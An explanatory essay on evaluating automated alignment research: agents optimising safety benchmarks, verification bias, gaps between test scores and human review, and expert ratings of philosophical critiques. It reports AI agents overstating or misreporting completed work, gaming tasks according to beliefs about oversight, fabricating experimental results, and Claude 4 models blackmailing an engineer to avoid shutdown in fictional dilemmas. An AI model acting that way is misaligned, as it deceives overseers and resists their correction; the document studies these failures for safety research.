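For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours on a small open model that showed the failure. An agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method and wrote a short paper describing it before seeing any results. After a monitoring model had approved the code, the agent trained the small model for about 30 minutes, and a separate program scored it on three to five public benchmarks. The rules forbade agents from training the small model to imitate a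 stronger one. On each benchmark, the score was the share of the safety gap closed:

closed = (trained model − untrained model) / (1 − untrained model)

Here 1 is a perfect benchmark score. The formula resembles PGR but doesn't require training a second model on true labels to find the ceiling. The researchers combined the benchmarks with a geometric mean, which multiplies the *n* scores together and takes the *n*th root. If a method closes 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none of it on a third, its ordinary average is 53% but its geometric mean is 0. An agent therefore had to improve on every benchmark to score above 0.

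The best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the failure, according to Anthropic's summary of the study.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 people with experience in AI safety research to propose methods, giving each up to eight hours. All 28 had already written a paper on at least one of the ten failures, and their 30 proposals covered seven of them. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours of searching. For deception, Anthropic's summary compares the agents' 85%, an average over the winning methods of several runs, with 20% for people, an average over the proposals of six researchers. The lead is much smaller when the agents' best method for deception is compared with the best human proposal, which it beat by 20% according to the same summary.

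The researchers acknowledge that this is not a like-for-like comparison. The agents could revise their ideas after every result, whereas people never saw how theirs scored. The agents' figure is also the best of about 150 scored methods, and picking the highest score favours lucky measurements. If 150 methods each truly closed 50% of the gap, and each measurement had an independent standard error of 3 points, the highest score would be about 58%. Luck on this scale would not explain the difference between 20% and 85%, but it could matter in a comparison with a strong human proposal. Chen and colleagues take the result as support for a division of labour in which people choose the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods and people refine them.

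To check that the gains were real, the researchers withheld one benchmark for each failure, so the agents never saw it or received a score from it. For prompt injection, in which a model obeys instructions hidden in the material it is processing, the withheld benchmark tested the model while it was using tools as an agent. On all ten failures, the agents' top-ranked method beat the untrained model on the withheld benchmark. When agents had optimised against only one benchmark, the result did not generalise.

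The researchers then used the withheld benchmarks to pick one leading method per failure for two further tests. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. They also appeared for almost every failure when tested with Petri, an auditing tool in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 invented scenarios, talked to the model under test and scored its worst behaviour. Petri was a cleaner test than the withheld benchmarks because nobody had used it to select these methods.

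In another trial, Claude Sonnet 5 had to improve an early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet gone through most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 could create training data but not new training methods. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used around 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

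This is impressive for so little data, but the comparison overstates the agent's success. Sonnet 5 was trying to raise the Petri score, so Petri was no longer an independent test, and 65% was the best result from all those attempts. The trial also covered only the ten failures, and Chen and colleagues caution that the finding does not directly apply to alignment overall.

### From a higher score to good research

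A rise in a metric is good evidence about the research only if it is larger than luck and selection would produce and also appears on new data and other models. Experiments can check both conditions, and the August study did so more thoroughly than the April one. But the metric must also measure the property people care about, and rerunning the same benchmark won't establish that.

For example, the deception benchmarks the agents worked on test whether a model, under pressure, states something it knows to be false. Chen and colleagues treat lying on instruction as a separate mechanism, and they required each withheld benchmark to test the same mechanism as the benchmarks the agents had worked on. This requirement makes sense for testing whether a fix generalises, but it also means that a model that has closed 85% of the gap may still deceive people in ways none of these benchmarks test. The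 reviewer in the opening case would have to judge how much such a score should reassure her that a model is not scheming.

Anthropic's summary lists several limitations of the study. The failures studied were narrower than those in production and did not include political bias, for example. Some failures are so rare or new that no benchmark for them exists. The researchers checked only a few capabilities, so an accepted method may have damaged others. Petri is only a proxy for real-world misalignment. The researchers also did not test whether the gains would survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

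Even the capabilities they did check may have suffered. The check flagged a method only if the trained model scored clearly below the untrained model after allowing for sampling error, which in practice required a drop of roughly 11 to 13 points. Scores for following instructions fell on all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them, yet every reported method passed. Chen and colleagues say that the check rules out a collapse but does not certify that capability is unchanged. We might expect drops just inside the limit from agents searching for the highest safety score the rules allow, although sampling error may account for some of them.

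The researchers also became more careful about how they described what decides success. In an earlier version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, they wrote that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. The later version refers to evaluations specified in advance, in contrast to open-ended human judgement, and its title limits the claim to well-characterised failures. The later wording is more accurate because fallible humans had chosen the benchmarks. For each benchmark, they had also inspected about 25 examples and 25 model responses by hand to decide whether the labels were right and whether the benchmark elicited the intended behaviour.

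A method that makes a model less sycophantic on several independent tests is still useful, even if it teaches nobody anything new. The agents mostly refined what the literature already favoured, and 98% of their proposals on sycophancy used one published technique. Wen and colleagues question whether research taste, the sense of which ideas are worth pursuing, matters much when agents can easily try many ideas. They also report that understanding and verifying the agents' methods took them far less time than inventing the methods would have, so a person can still read the winning method as a second check on the score. Wen and colleagues expect this to become harder if training rewards agents only for outcomes.

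Agents have done less well on projects where part of the job is deciding what counts as success. In the production work described in *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (2026), an agent became fixated on its main metric. It helped to report several metrics, explain why each one mattered and have people check the work between runs, but the agent never questioned the metric itself. In two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), agents managed the engineering without help but were poor at judging when to act on feedback and what would make a compelling result. They also struggled to find a new approach when their hypotheses were false. *Into the Unknown* (2026) examined 64 attempts at open scientific problems and found that agents often treated limited checks as proof that they had met broader requirements. Some agents also replaced the assigned work with something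 narrower without permission.

These weaknesses matter less in the Anthropic studies because people chose the goal and the test of success before the agents started. The agents' success is evidence that they can search well for methods, but much weaker evidence that they could have set up the problem.

### Whether metrics open up fuzzier problems

Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and testing ideas to designing evaluations, meaning data, models and metrics that agents can optimise against without overfitting. In *Alignment is not solved*, Leike argued that researchers could already measure progress in many areas, using PGR for scalable oversight, automated audits for the behaviour of production models, and automated attacks for control, which aims to prevent harm even from a misaligned model. He suggested that for other areas they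 could write a careful scoring guide, let agents optimise against it and keep repairing it until it was hard to exploit.

Anthropic makes the more ambitious argument that much better methods for weak-to-strong supervision, if they worked across domains, could help with research that has no clear metric. Its example is scoping a research project. People can judge this only imperfectly, so their judgements would serve as weak labels for training a strong model, using a method that had recovered most of the gap on checkable tasks. If the method worked as well here, the trained model would judge projects better than the people who had labelled them, and could then evaluate other agents' work.

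Nobody could calculate PGR for this use of the method, because nobody has true labels for well-scoped projects. Confidence would have to come from the method's record on other tasks, which so far consists of a few transfers with mixed results. If a method worked on twenty varied tasks with no adjustment, it would be reasonable to expect some success on the next, but less so if the first twenty were all crisp and the next was fuzzy.

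Bowkis and colleagues object that people make fuzzy judgements before this point, when they decide what a score on a proxy implies about alignment. In their example, developers who want an agent to design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest train it on an easier task, predicting the results of existing honesty evaluations, and hope that the skill carries over. But if those evaluations do not reliably measure honesty, the agent may learn only to predict a bad measure. To check whether the skill carried over, someone would have to evaluate the experiments the agent designed, which was the original difficulty.

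They expect this to get worse when agents also propose the metrics. People devised PGR and can argue about its faults. An agent's metric is more likely to have faults that people overlook, and all later research that optimises for it will share those faults.

Good metrics may also take a long time to measure. Training runs of 30 minutes let an agent try hundreds of ideas, but some failures may appear only when a model works on its own for days. Chen and colleagues worry that alignment would then improve more slowly than capabilities, because feedback on capabilities is easier to get.

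Both sides say that people must make sure the evaluations are sound, but Anthropic's approach greatly reduces the number of things people have to judge. In the August study, agents proposed 1,601 methods, far too many for anyone to assess one by one, while the researchers had to validate only about fifty safety benchmarks. They could therefore examine each benchmark much more carefully than they could have examined each method. But a mistake about a benchmark does more damage than a mistake about a single method. If the deception benchmarks miss the kind of deception that would matter in a scheming model, the scores of well over a hundred methods are misleading in the same way.

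## Whether checkable tasks give a biased picture

An oversight method that does well on exam questions, or a training method that raises a benchmark score, has succeeded on tasks that somebody could check. This evidence leaves out the tasks that nobody can check.

Suppose that a share *p* of an overseer's tasks is checkable. She is right on a fraction *a* of those and on an unknown fraction *u* of the rest. Her overall accuracy is then

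*p*·*a* + (1 − *p*)·*u*

Since *u* could be anything from 0 to 1, her overall accuracy lies between *p*·*a* and *p*·*a* + (1 − *p*). If 30% of tasks are checkable and she judges 90% of them correctly, the range is 27% to 97%. Its width is 1 − *p*, or 70 points, and testing her on more checkable tasks doesn't reduce it, because that only gives a more precise estimate of *a*.

Only an assumption about *u* can narrow the range. If her verdicts are yes or no, we might assume she does at least as well as a coin toss, which raises the lower limit to 62%. Even this modest-sounding assumption excludes the case that most worries Bowkis and colleagues, in which human judgement is systematically wrong. If we assume instead that *u* is within 20 points of *a*, the range narrows to between 76% and 97%. That would be a useful estimate, but how close *u* is to *a* is most of what we wanted to find out.

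### Verification bias in medicine

Medical researchers have long dealt with a similar problem, called verification bias. They evaluate a new diagnostic test by comparing its results with those of a definitive test, such as a biopsy. Often only some patients have the definitive test, and accuracy figures that leave out the others can be badly wrong.

Suppose 1,000 patients take the new test, and 200 test positive while 800 test negative. Doctors biopsy all 200 positives but only 80 of the negatives, and find the disease in 150 of the positives and 5 of the negatives. Among the patients with biopsies, the new test detected 150 of 155 cases, a sensitivity of 97%. But the 80 negatives represent all 800, so about 50 people with negative results probably have the disease. The test's sensitivity is then about 150 out of 200, or 75%.

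The same data understate how well the test identifies healthy people. It gave a negative result to only 75 of the 125 healthy patients who had biopsies (60%), but to about 750 of the 800 healthy patients overall (94%). So verification bias can make a test look better or worse than it is, even within one study.

The corrected figures in this example use the standard method, which Begg and Greenes developed. It applies the rate of disease among verified patients with a given test result to unverified patients with the same result. The method assumes that, among patients with the same test result, whether a patient has the definitive test is unrelated to whether they have the disease. Statisticians call this assumption "missing at random". *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies* explains that the correction goes wrong if doctors also use other information to decide whom to refer.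 For example, if they had chosen those 80 patients because of worrying symptoms, the other 720 would probably have a lower rate of disease, and the estimate of 50 would be too high. Todd Alonzo notes that every correction for verification bias makes some assumption about why results are missing.

For oversight, the equivalent assumption is that among pieces of work that received the same verdict, the verdict is as likely to be right for work that cannot be checked as for work that can. This seems unlikely. Work is often uncheckable because it depends on a long chain of judgements or because nobody agrees on a method, and both would also make a reviewer's verdict more likely to be wrong.

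If cost is the only obstacle to checking, a company can make the assumption true by choosing at random which of its reviewers' verdicts to investigate thoroughly. Random sampling can't help with tasks that nobody can check at all, because even a thorough investigation wouldn't show whether the verdicts were right. Medical statisticians who don't want to assume that results are missing at random can instead calculate lower and upper limits, one of several approaches compared in *Verification bias on sensitivity and specificity measurements in diagnostic medicine*. The range of 27% to 97% for the overseer is based on the same idea.

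### Which way the bias might run

Results on checkable tasks may overstate how well oversight works on other tasks, for two reasons. Experimenters choose questions with clear answers, which are probably easier to judge than questions on which experts disagree. Developers also concentrate training on checkable tasks, because a program can score the answers. METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 says that we might therefore expect AI systems to do better on tasks with automatic scoring than on other tasks. This would affect AI assistants that help an overseer as well as the agents she oversees. For example, a critic model trained on thousands of programming problems may be good at finding bugs but much worse at finding the weak step in an argument about how a model will behave.

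Other features of the experiments could make oversight look worse than it would be in practice. Researchers deliberately handicap the judges in sandwiching experiments, whereas the reviewer of a safety report may have expert knowledge, a week to read and the power to ask for more experiments. A real adviser might also be wrong less often than a consultant who has to defend the wrong answer half the time.

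These handicaps lower the judge's accuracy, so an experiment can understate how accurate real overseers will be. The same experiment can also overstate how much they will gain from debate. A judge who cannot see the story starts at about chance, which leaves debate a lot of room to improve her verdicts, and a handicapped consultant is easy to beat. These errors affect different quantities, so we can't assume that they cancel out.

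### Passing the tests and passing review

One way to study the bias is to score the same work twice, once automatically and once by a person who considers everything that matters. METR did this with code in August 2025 and again in March 2026.

In the first study, an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken the projects' developers 1.3 hours on average. In 38% of attempts, the agent's code passed all of the developers' tests, which the agent could not see. METR's staff reviewed 15 attempts and judged that the projects could not have adopted the code from any of them without substantial further work.

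Four of these 15 attempts had passed all the tests. One of the four still had a fault in its main function, all four lacked adequate tests of their own, and three had poor documentation. METR estimated that fixing each one would take a person 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time the original developers had taken for a typical task. So the agent had done useful work, but the work was not finished, as the automatic score had implied. Apart from faults in the main function, problems were about as common in attempts that passed the tests as in those that failed, which suggests that the score was a poor guide to the other things the reviewers cared about. Four attempts are too few to be confident about this.

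METR's staff do not normally decide what these projects accept. Both projects also have unusually strict standards, and the agent used a fairly basic set-up.

For the second study, METR recruited four maintainers, the people who decide which changes an open-source project accepts. Their three projects all appear in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark that uses tests to grade fixes for real software issues. The maintainers reviewed 296 changes written by five AI models and 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. METR did not tell them who or what had written each change.

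The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human-written changes, although all of these had been accepted the first time. METR used this figure as a baseline, so a model whose changes the maintainers accepted 34% of the time would get an adjusted score of 50%, because 34 is half of 68. On average, the models scored 24 points lower with the maintainers than with the automatic grader after this adjustment, and 35 points lower without it. Together the two gaps imply that a little under 58% of the models' attempts passed the automatic grader's tests, and that the maintainers would have accepted about 23%, or a little over 33% after the adjustment.

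Some of the rejected changes were merely untidy or broke a project's conventions, but others failed to fix the issue or damaged other code. METR also tried a more lenient standard, counting a change as a success if the maintainer rated it more than 80% of the way to being acceptable, but the scores were still roughly half those from the tests.

The automatic tests often approved work that the maintainers would have turned down, but they rarely rejected good work. METR also gave the maintainers 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found that the tests had wrongly rejected a valid fix for only one issue.

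METR does not conclude that the agents were incapable of acceptable work. Each had one attempt and no feedback, whereas human developers usually revise their changes after a review. The maintainers also worked without some of their usual automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the old human-written changes. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which is more than a year old, so the gap may be different for current models. The maintainers' scores rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the test scores, but METR considers this weak evidence. When METR included only models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1.

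Both comparisons were possible only because tests existed. For the August study, METR chose tasks for which a developer had written many good tests, and it warns that such tasks may be more clearly defined than most. The results show how much an automatic score can leave out on checkable tasks, but they don't directly measure how much worse agents or overseers do when there is no such score.

These findings make the range of 27% to 97% less reliable, because its lower limit depends on the answer key being right. If an overseer matches the test results 90% of the time, but many of the changes that pass are unacceptable, her real accuracy on checkable tasks is probably below 90%. But the 68% baseline shows that expert review is not a perfect answer key either. Without that baseline, METR would have blamed the AI models for about 11 points of disagreement that the maintainers' strictness or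 inconsistency can explain.

### Overselling on work that is hard to check

Checkable tasks could give a more seriously biased picture if AI systems behave differently on work that people can't easily check. In April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reported that they did in his experience, which was mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

In one example, Greenblatt asked Opus 4.5 to convert a program so that it could handle several operations at once and stop partway through them. The agent wrote new versions of most of the functions but left the program using the old ones. The agent also did not add the ability to stop, and it did no testing. The existing tests passed because they still ran the old code. In its report, the agent described the result as an "additive approach" that kept the old versions for compatibility. When Greenblatt asked whether it had actually made the conversion,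 it said it had not.

Greenblatt found that one AI agent could usually review another's work well when the work was simpler. On harder work, the reviewer sometimes wrongly concluded from the first agent's write-up that it had succeeded, occasionally after he had told the reviewer to look for that exact kind of cheating. The reviewer's ratings could also correlate surprisingly poorly with real progress, partly because runs in which the agent cheated got less done but looked better. He designed checks for two problems and estimates that they solved about 80% of one and 50% of the other, but the checks depended on his judgement of what was going wrong.

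He thinks the likely cause is training in which graders reward work for looking successful, and he doesn't think these models are deliberately sabotaging anything. If he is right, the missing-at-random assumption fails and checkable tasks would understate the problem, because AI systems would do their most misleading work on the tasks where nobody has the answers.

This account comes from one practitioner, who says he often gives agents very hard tasks and lets them run for a long time on their own. He expects this to make these problems more common than in ordinary use. He also says he can't always tell misalignment from a lack of ability, and that some people told him overselling was less of a problem with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. He estimated a roughly 70% chance that these problems would be greatly reduced within a year for work like his own. But he thought similar problems would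 very likely persist on tasks where experts often disagree and checking is not much easier than doing the work.

Greenblatt writes that many people, especially employees of AI companies, disagree with him and believe that current systems are well aligned. He adds that Anthropic's assessments of Opus 4.5 and 4.6 would give a reader the same impression. He attributes part of the difference to his unusual way of using the models and part to Anthropic relying too much on its own measurements.

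Later studies have measured overselling, and their results vary widely by setting. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, gave twelve models five tasks that involved reviewing a collection of files, such as a security audit or a check of mathematical proofs. Each agent's transcript showed which files it had opened, so the researchers could check this without judging the quality of the review. They counted a file as opened if the agent had seen even a single line unique to it.

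In 68% of the 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file unopened. About 80% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report, which either claimed a complete review (52.8%) or did not disclose the gap (27.5%). Agents that falsely claimed to have reviewed everything missed 58% of the faults the researchers had planted, compared with 32% for agents that had opened every file. More capable models from the same company were no more honest about incomplete work. However, Smyth and colleagues deliberately made the tasks demanding because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They warn against applying these rates to other kinds of work.

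The research organisation Transluce studied ordinary use instead. For *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, which was inspired by Greenblatt's account, it used an AI judge to examine 8,600 real coding sessions. It found severe overselling in 1.8% of the sessions that came from a public dataset. This is much lower than the 55% of all runs that were misleading in the file-review tasks, but Transluce counted only severe cases that the transcript alone could prove. Its researchers also found that misleading omissions were hard to detect, because a judge had to check the whole transcript to establish that something was missing.

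*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* has a selection problem of its own. 

This 2026 study starts from cases where a user challenged an agent's report and the agent then admitted that a claim was false or unsupported. Overstated success was the most common type, at 69.3%. But the sample includes only claims that a user doubted, so false claims that nobody noticed could follow a different pattern.

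Agents also misreport scientific work, which is closer to a safety report. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a paper on errors in articles written by AI agents, cites an earlier benchmark in which coding agents produced fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of the cases inspected.

All of these studies support Greenblatt's claim that agents oversell their work. None of them tests whether the same agent oversells more as its work becomes harder to check, because each study needed evidence that could prove a report false. *Why do models task game* comes closer. In its experiments, whether DeepSeek v4 Pro gamed a task, by pursuing a good score instead of what the user wanted, depended partly on what the model believed about oversight and about how capable the grader was. If other models are similar, their behavior on tasks with a reliable grader would be a poor guide to their behavior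 on tasks without one.

### Whether good behaviour carries over

Developers cannot train a model on every situation it will meet, so they rely on good behaviour in some situations carrying over to others. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied how well this works at Anthropic. They started from a known failure, in which Claude 4 models facing fictional dilemmas sometimes took seriously harmful actions, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down.

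The researchers trained versions of Claude Sonnet 4 on different data and tested each on three kinds of dilemma, which offered a chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The most obvious approach was to train the model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which an AI system had behaved well. They also tried examples in which the AI explained its ethical reasoning more fully, and a quite different kind of data in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the AI gave careful advice.

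| Training data | Amount (tokens, or word pieces) | Harmful actions in the test dilemmas |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | none | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour | about 30 million | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, good behaviour with fuller ethical reasoning | about 30 million | 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million | 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas | 3 million | about 1% |

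The advice worked as well as the best direct training, using about a twenty-eighth of the data. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. Without a step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution (the company's statement of how Claude should behave), the rate of harmful actions was 19%. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AI systems cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%, though none of the stories was specifically about blackmail.

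The best direct training and the training on advice did equally well on the test dilemmas. But in a broader automated audit, the model trained on advice had the best overall score for misaligned behaviour, while direct training had not reduced misalignment on the audit's measures. Kutasov and colleagues consider direct training risky because it makes the problem harder to detect without doing much to solve it. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on similar dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not had that training.

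This is good evidence that training can carry over to rather different situations, and that success on one test can be misleading. The researchers could tell training that carried over from misleading success because they had a second test. They acknowledge that the audit covers a limited set of failures, that most of the experiments used smaller models, and that they can't rule out harmful behaviour in situations they didn't test.

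OpenAI's researchers had less success with a related method in *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026). They trained one copy of a model similar to o4-mini on 230,000 documents about fictional AI systems that behaved well. A second copy got the same number of documents about AI systems that behaved badly, and a third got neither set. All three then had the same reasoning training and no safety training.

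On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies ranked in the expected order. In more realistic conversations, the copy trained on good examples and the copy trained on bad ones behaved about equally well, and both did at least as well as the third. When the models acted as agents, no two copies differed significantly on average. A researcher who looked only at the multiple-choice questions would have concluded that the method worked.

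A second team at OpenAI got a much more encouraging result from reinforcement learning. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) mixed a small amount of training in traits such as honesty and openness to correction into a model's ordinary training. On 44 of 53 benchmarks that were not part of the training, the model beat a comparison model trained with the same amount of computing power. Training these traits only on health conversations improved scores for deception and other problems outside health, and training them without any health or science conversations still improved scores on health.

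These results don't strictly contradict one another. One OpenAI team trained a model to predict stories about other AI systems, while the other rewarded a model's own conduct. Kutasov and colleagues also used documents, but theirs explained the values behind good behaviour, and their later training included safety. Any of these differences could have affected the results, and no experiment has varied them one at a time.

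Performance on the training task may not show how a model will behave on other tasks. In an experiment by Anthropic, researchers trained one copy of a small model on documents that explained certain cheese preferences as support for affordable products, and another copy on documents that explained the same preferences as support for American culture. They then trained both copies identically to prefer those cheeses. The first copy went on to prefer more affordable art, transport and fashion, and the second generalised in line with its own documents. A test limited to cheese would probably not have revealed the difference.

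### Measuring transfer without an answer

In all of these experiments, researchers could measure behaviour in the new situation, but they can't do this for the judgements that matter most in alignment research. In the honesty example from Bowkis and colleagues, developers train an agent on an easier task, the training proxy, because they can't reliably evaluate its work on the true task. For the same reason, they can't measure whether the training carried over to the true task.

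Some people expect that training models on a widening range of checkable tasks will also make them good at tasks that can't be checked. They can point out that models already do well at some fuzzy tasks, such as writing. Bowkis and colleagues reply that people are fairly good at judging writing, so models could have learned it directly from human feedback. This is a reasonable objection to the example, but it doesn't show that transfer to harder judgements will fail. The health experiments are better evidence of transfer, because the researchers excluded the tested subject from the special training. But even in those experiments, doctors could write down what a good answer should contain.

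Bowkis and colleagues see two ways out of this circularity. One is a theory of generalisation good enough to predict which proxies will work, so that nobody has to measure performance on the true task. They suggest it could come from studying models' internal workings or from the mathematics of learning. Researchers could test such a theory by using it to predict the results of transfer experiments between checkable tasks before running them.

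So far, the results of these experiments have mostly surprised the people who run them. Jagadeesh and colleagues did not initially expect the effects of training on health alone to spread so widely. OpenAI's other team has no good explanation for why bad examples sometimes produced better behaviour than good ones. Kutasov and colleagues don't fully understand why models learned the constitution better from documents than from conversations. Wen and colleagues had to try their agents' idea on a production model to find out that it gave no clear improvement there.

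Even a theory with an excellent record on checkable tasks would need further support. If models behave differently when they believe nobody can grade their work, the theory has to account for that difference, but tests with a reliable grader may never reveal it. Experimenters could partly address this by convincing a model that its grader is weak while keeping a good answer key themselves, provided the model does not detect the deception.

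The other option is to evaluate the true task better. Bowkis and colleagues suggest choosing and training judges more carefully, or having reviewers actively look for flaws, but they doubt that this will be enough. They are more hopeful about methods that split a hard judgement into easier ones. Such a method could be useful even if it is slow and expensive, because developers could use it on a sample of the agent's work to validate a cheap proxy, then train on the proxy.

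But somebody also has to validate the evaluation method. Splitting the task helps with this only if people judge the parts more reliably than the whole, and Bowkis and colleagues say it is an open question how far this holds for alignment research. Some parts are clearly easier to judge. The file-review experiments checked whether an agent had read what it claimed to have read, but not whether its conclusions were sound. If checks like this raised the checkable share of an overseer's judgements from 30% to 50%, and she was still right on 90% of those, the possible range for her overall accuracy would narrow from 27–97% to 45–95%. Most of the remaining uncertainty would be about judgements such as how much an experiment on one model reveals about another, which nobody yet knows how to break into parts that people can reliably check.

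## Expert ratings as the reference

When nobody has an answer key, experimenters can try to use expert opinion instead. The simplest method, treating the majority view of several experts as correct, works badly for conceptual questions, since philosophers have argued about free will and the right moral theory for centuries without settling much. Cooper and colleagues therefore ask experts only how good a particular argument is.

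### From conclusions to arguments

The approach rests on two claims. The first is that people can judge an argument about a conceptual question more easily, and with less disagreement, than they can answer the question itself, especially if they can see what the argument responds to. The second is that judging arguments helps people reach conclusions.

Suppose Alice proposes utilitarianism, the view that the right action is the one that produces the most well-being overall. Bob might object that people's moral intuitions about some cases seem to depend on more than consequences, or that the theory runs into trouble when the amounts of well-being are infinite. Supporters and opponents of utilitarianism can agree, without settling whether it is true, that both objections are sensible if Alice hasn't addressed them and that the one about intuitions is more central. They can also agree that the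 one about infinity hardly matters if she limited her proposal to finite cases.

As evidence for the first claim, Cooper and colleagues point out that both sides of a philosophical debate often agree on which arguments are important, and that textbooks mostly teach arguments rather than answers. This is suggestive, but people can agree that an argument is important and still disagree about whether it succeeds. Asking people to rate arguments and measuring how much their ratings differ gives better evidence.

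The researchers collected 442 positions on subjects including AI safety, decision theory, ethics, philosophy of mind and politics, and 951 critiques of them. AI models wrote about half of the critiques. Emery Cooper rated 946 of the critiques, and five other people contributed 512 more ratings. Even a short critique usually took 5 to 15 minutes to rate. When the team offered the data to other researchers, in *Conceptual reasoning dataset v0.1 available*, only a small minority of the items concerned AI safety or decision theory, so most of the evidence about agreement comes from other subjects.

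### Rating a critique

One position in the dataset is an attempt to derive an "ought" from an "is", or a moral conclusion from purely factual premises, which many philosophers think is impossible. The premises are that Aunt Dahlia believes Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline, and that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true. It follows that Bertie ought to marry Madeline.

One objection is that premise 1 already contains an "ought". This is a bad objection, because premise 1 is only a report of what somebody believes, and a person can accept it without accepting any moral claim. Another objection is that the argument works only if premise 2 implies that people ought to do whatever Aunt Dahlia believes they ought to do, which is a moral claim.

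The table shows Cooper's ratings of both critiques on each of the seven parts of the rubric. It also shows Claude Opus 4's ratings of the bad critique, which were among the model's largest mistakes on the dataset.

| Dimension | What the rater estimates, from 0 to 1 | Premise 1 critique: Cooper | Premise 1 critique: Opus 4 | Premise 2 critique: Cooper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrality | How much the position depends on the claims under attack | 1 | 1 | 1 |
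| Strength | How far the critique refutes those claims | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Correctness | How much of the critique is true | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Clarity | How well a careful reader can pin down its meaning | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Dead weight | How much of it adds nothing to the argument | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Single issue | Whether it sticks to one objection | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Overall | How good it is, all things considered | 0 | 0.9 | 1 |

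Centrality multiplied by strength gives the share of the position that a critique refutes. If the product is 0.25, a reader who began fully convinced should lower her confidence by a quarter. The product is more reliable than either number alone. Suppose a critic shows that a voting system lacks some unimportant property. We can read this as refuting a minor claim or as failing to refute a major one, but the product is low either way.

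The rubric gives no credit for appeals to authority. A critique of dualism, the view that mind and body are separate, gets a strength of 0 if it says only that most philosophers reject dualism.

### How closely the raters agreed

To compare two sets of ratings, Cooper and colleagues calculate a loss, which is 0 when the ratings are identical. Writing Δ for the difference between two raters, and provided that the reference rater found the critique reasonably clear, the loss is

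0.5·|Δ overall| + 0.2·|Δ(centrality × strength)| + 0.1·|Δ clarity| + 0.1·|Δ correctness| + 0.05·|Δ dead weight| + 0.05·|Δ single issue|

For the premise 1 critique, the loss between Opus 4 and Cooper is 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.1 = 0.73. Another rater, Chi Nguyen, gave the critique a strength of 0.1 and an overall score of 0.05 and otherwise matched Cooper, so the loss between her and Cooper is only 0.045.

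Three people rated more than 100 critiques that Cooper had also rated. The researchers compared each person's ratings, and those of GPT-5, the best model at the time, with Cooper's first ratings of the same critiques.

| Second rater | Critiques | Second rater's loss | GPT-5's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caspar Oesterheld | 209 | 0.139 | 0.208 |
| Alexander Kastner | 127 | 0.159 | 0.204 |
| Chi Nguyen | 103 | 0.151 | 0.211 |

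The human raters' ratings were closer to Cooper's than GPT-5's were, though the margins of error overlap for Kastner. These figures cover only the first ratings. For a more thorough test, the team chose 52 critiques at random. Four people rated all of them and two more rated some, without seeing one another's ratings. They then spent seven to eight hours in two meetings discussing their disagreements, and were told not to change a rating merely because others disagreed.

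Raters' average losses against the group's final average ranged from 0.081 to 0.127 before the discussion and from 0.058 to 0.069 afterwards. GPT-5's average loss was 0.169. The raters narrowed the vast majority of their large disagreements to 0.3 or less.

Three disagreements stayed large. In the first, raters read a text differently and still found each other's readings implausible. The second concerned a thought experiment about freedom, which compares a person born without legs with one whose legs the government removed at birth. The critic thinks it counterintuitive to call only the second person unfree to walk, and the raters' overall scores for this critique ranged from 0.35 to 0.78. The third was about a proposal to make every residential district match the country's ethnic proportions, relocating households if necessary. A critic replied that people have a right to choose where they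 live. The raters disagreed about whether anyone making the proposal would already have accounted for this, and their scores ranged from 0.13 to 0.70.

The raters could agree that Opus 4 had misread the argument about Aunt Dahlia without sharing an intuition. The critiques about freedom and housing are harder to rate because a rater has to decide how much weight an intuition or a right deserves, and people who argue over the conclusion disagree about that too. Judging arguments therefore reduces the problem of missing ground truth but doesn't remove it.

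### What extra reasoning adds

Cooper and colleagues also tested how well models rank critiques of the same position. They weighted each wrongly ordered pair by the gap between its human scores, so ranking a terrible critique above an excellent one added far more to the error than swapping two of similar quality. GPT-5's error was 0.080, compared with 0.173 for random ratings.

AI companies train "reasoning" models to work through a problem at length before answering. This has greatly improved their mathematics and programming, but it made little difference on the conceptual questions here. In ten comparisons between similar models with and without reasoning, the reasoning version did better in six, worse in three and equally well in one, and most of the differences were within the margin of error. The researchers' best guess is that companies train this ability mainly on tasks with checkable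 answers, and that it doesn't carry over to conceptual questions.

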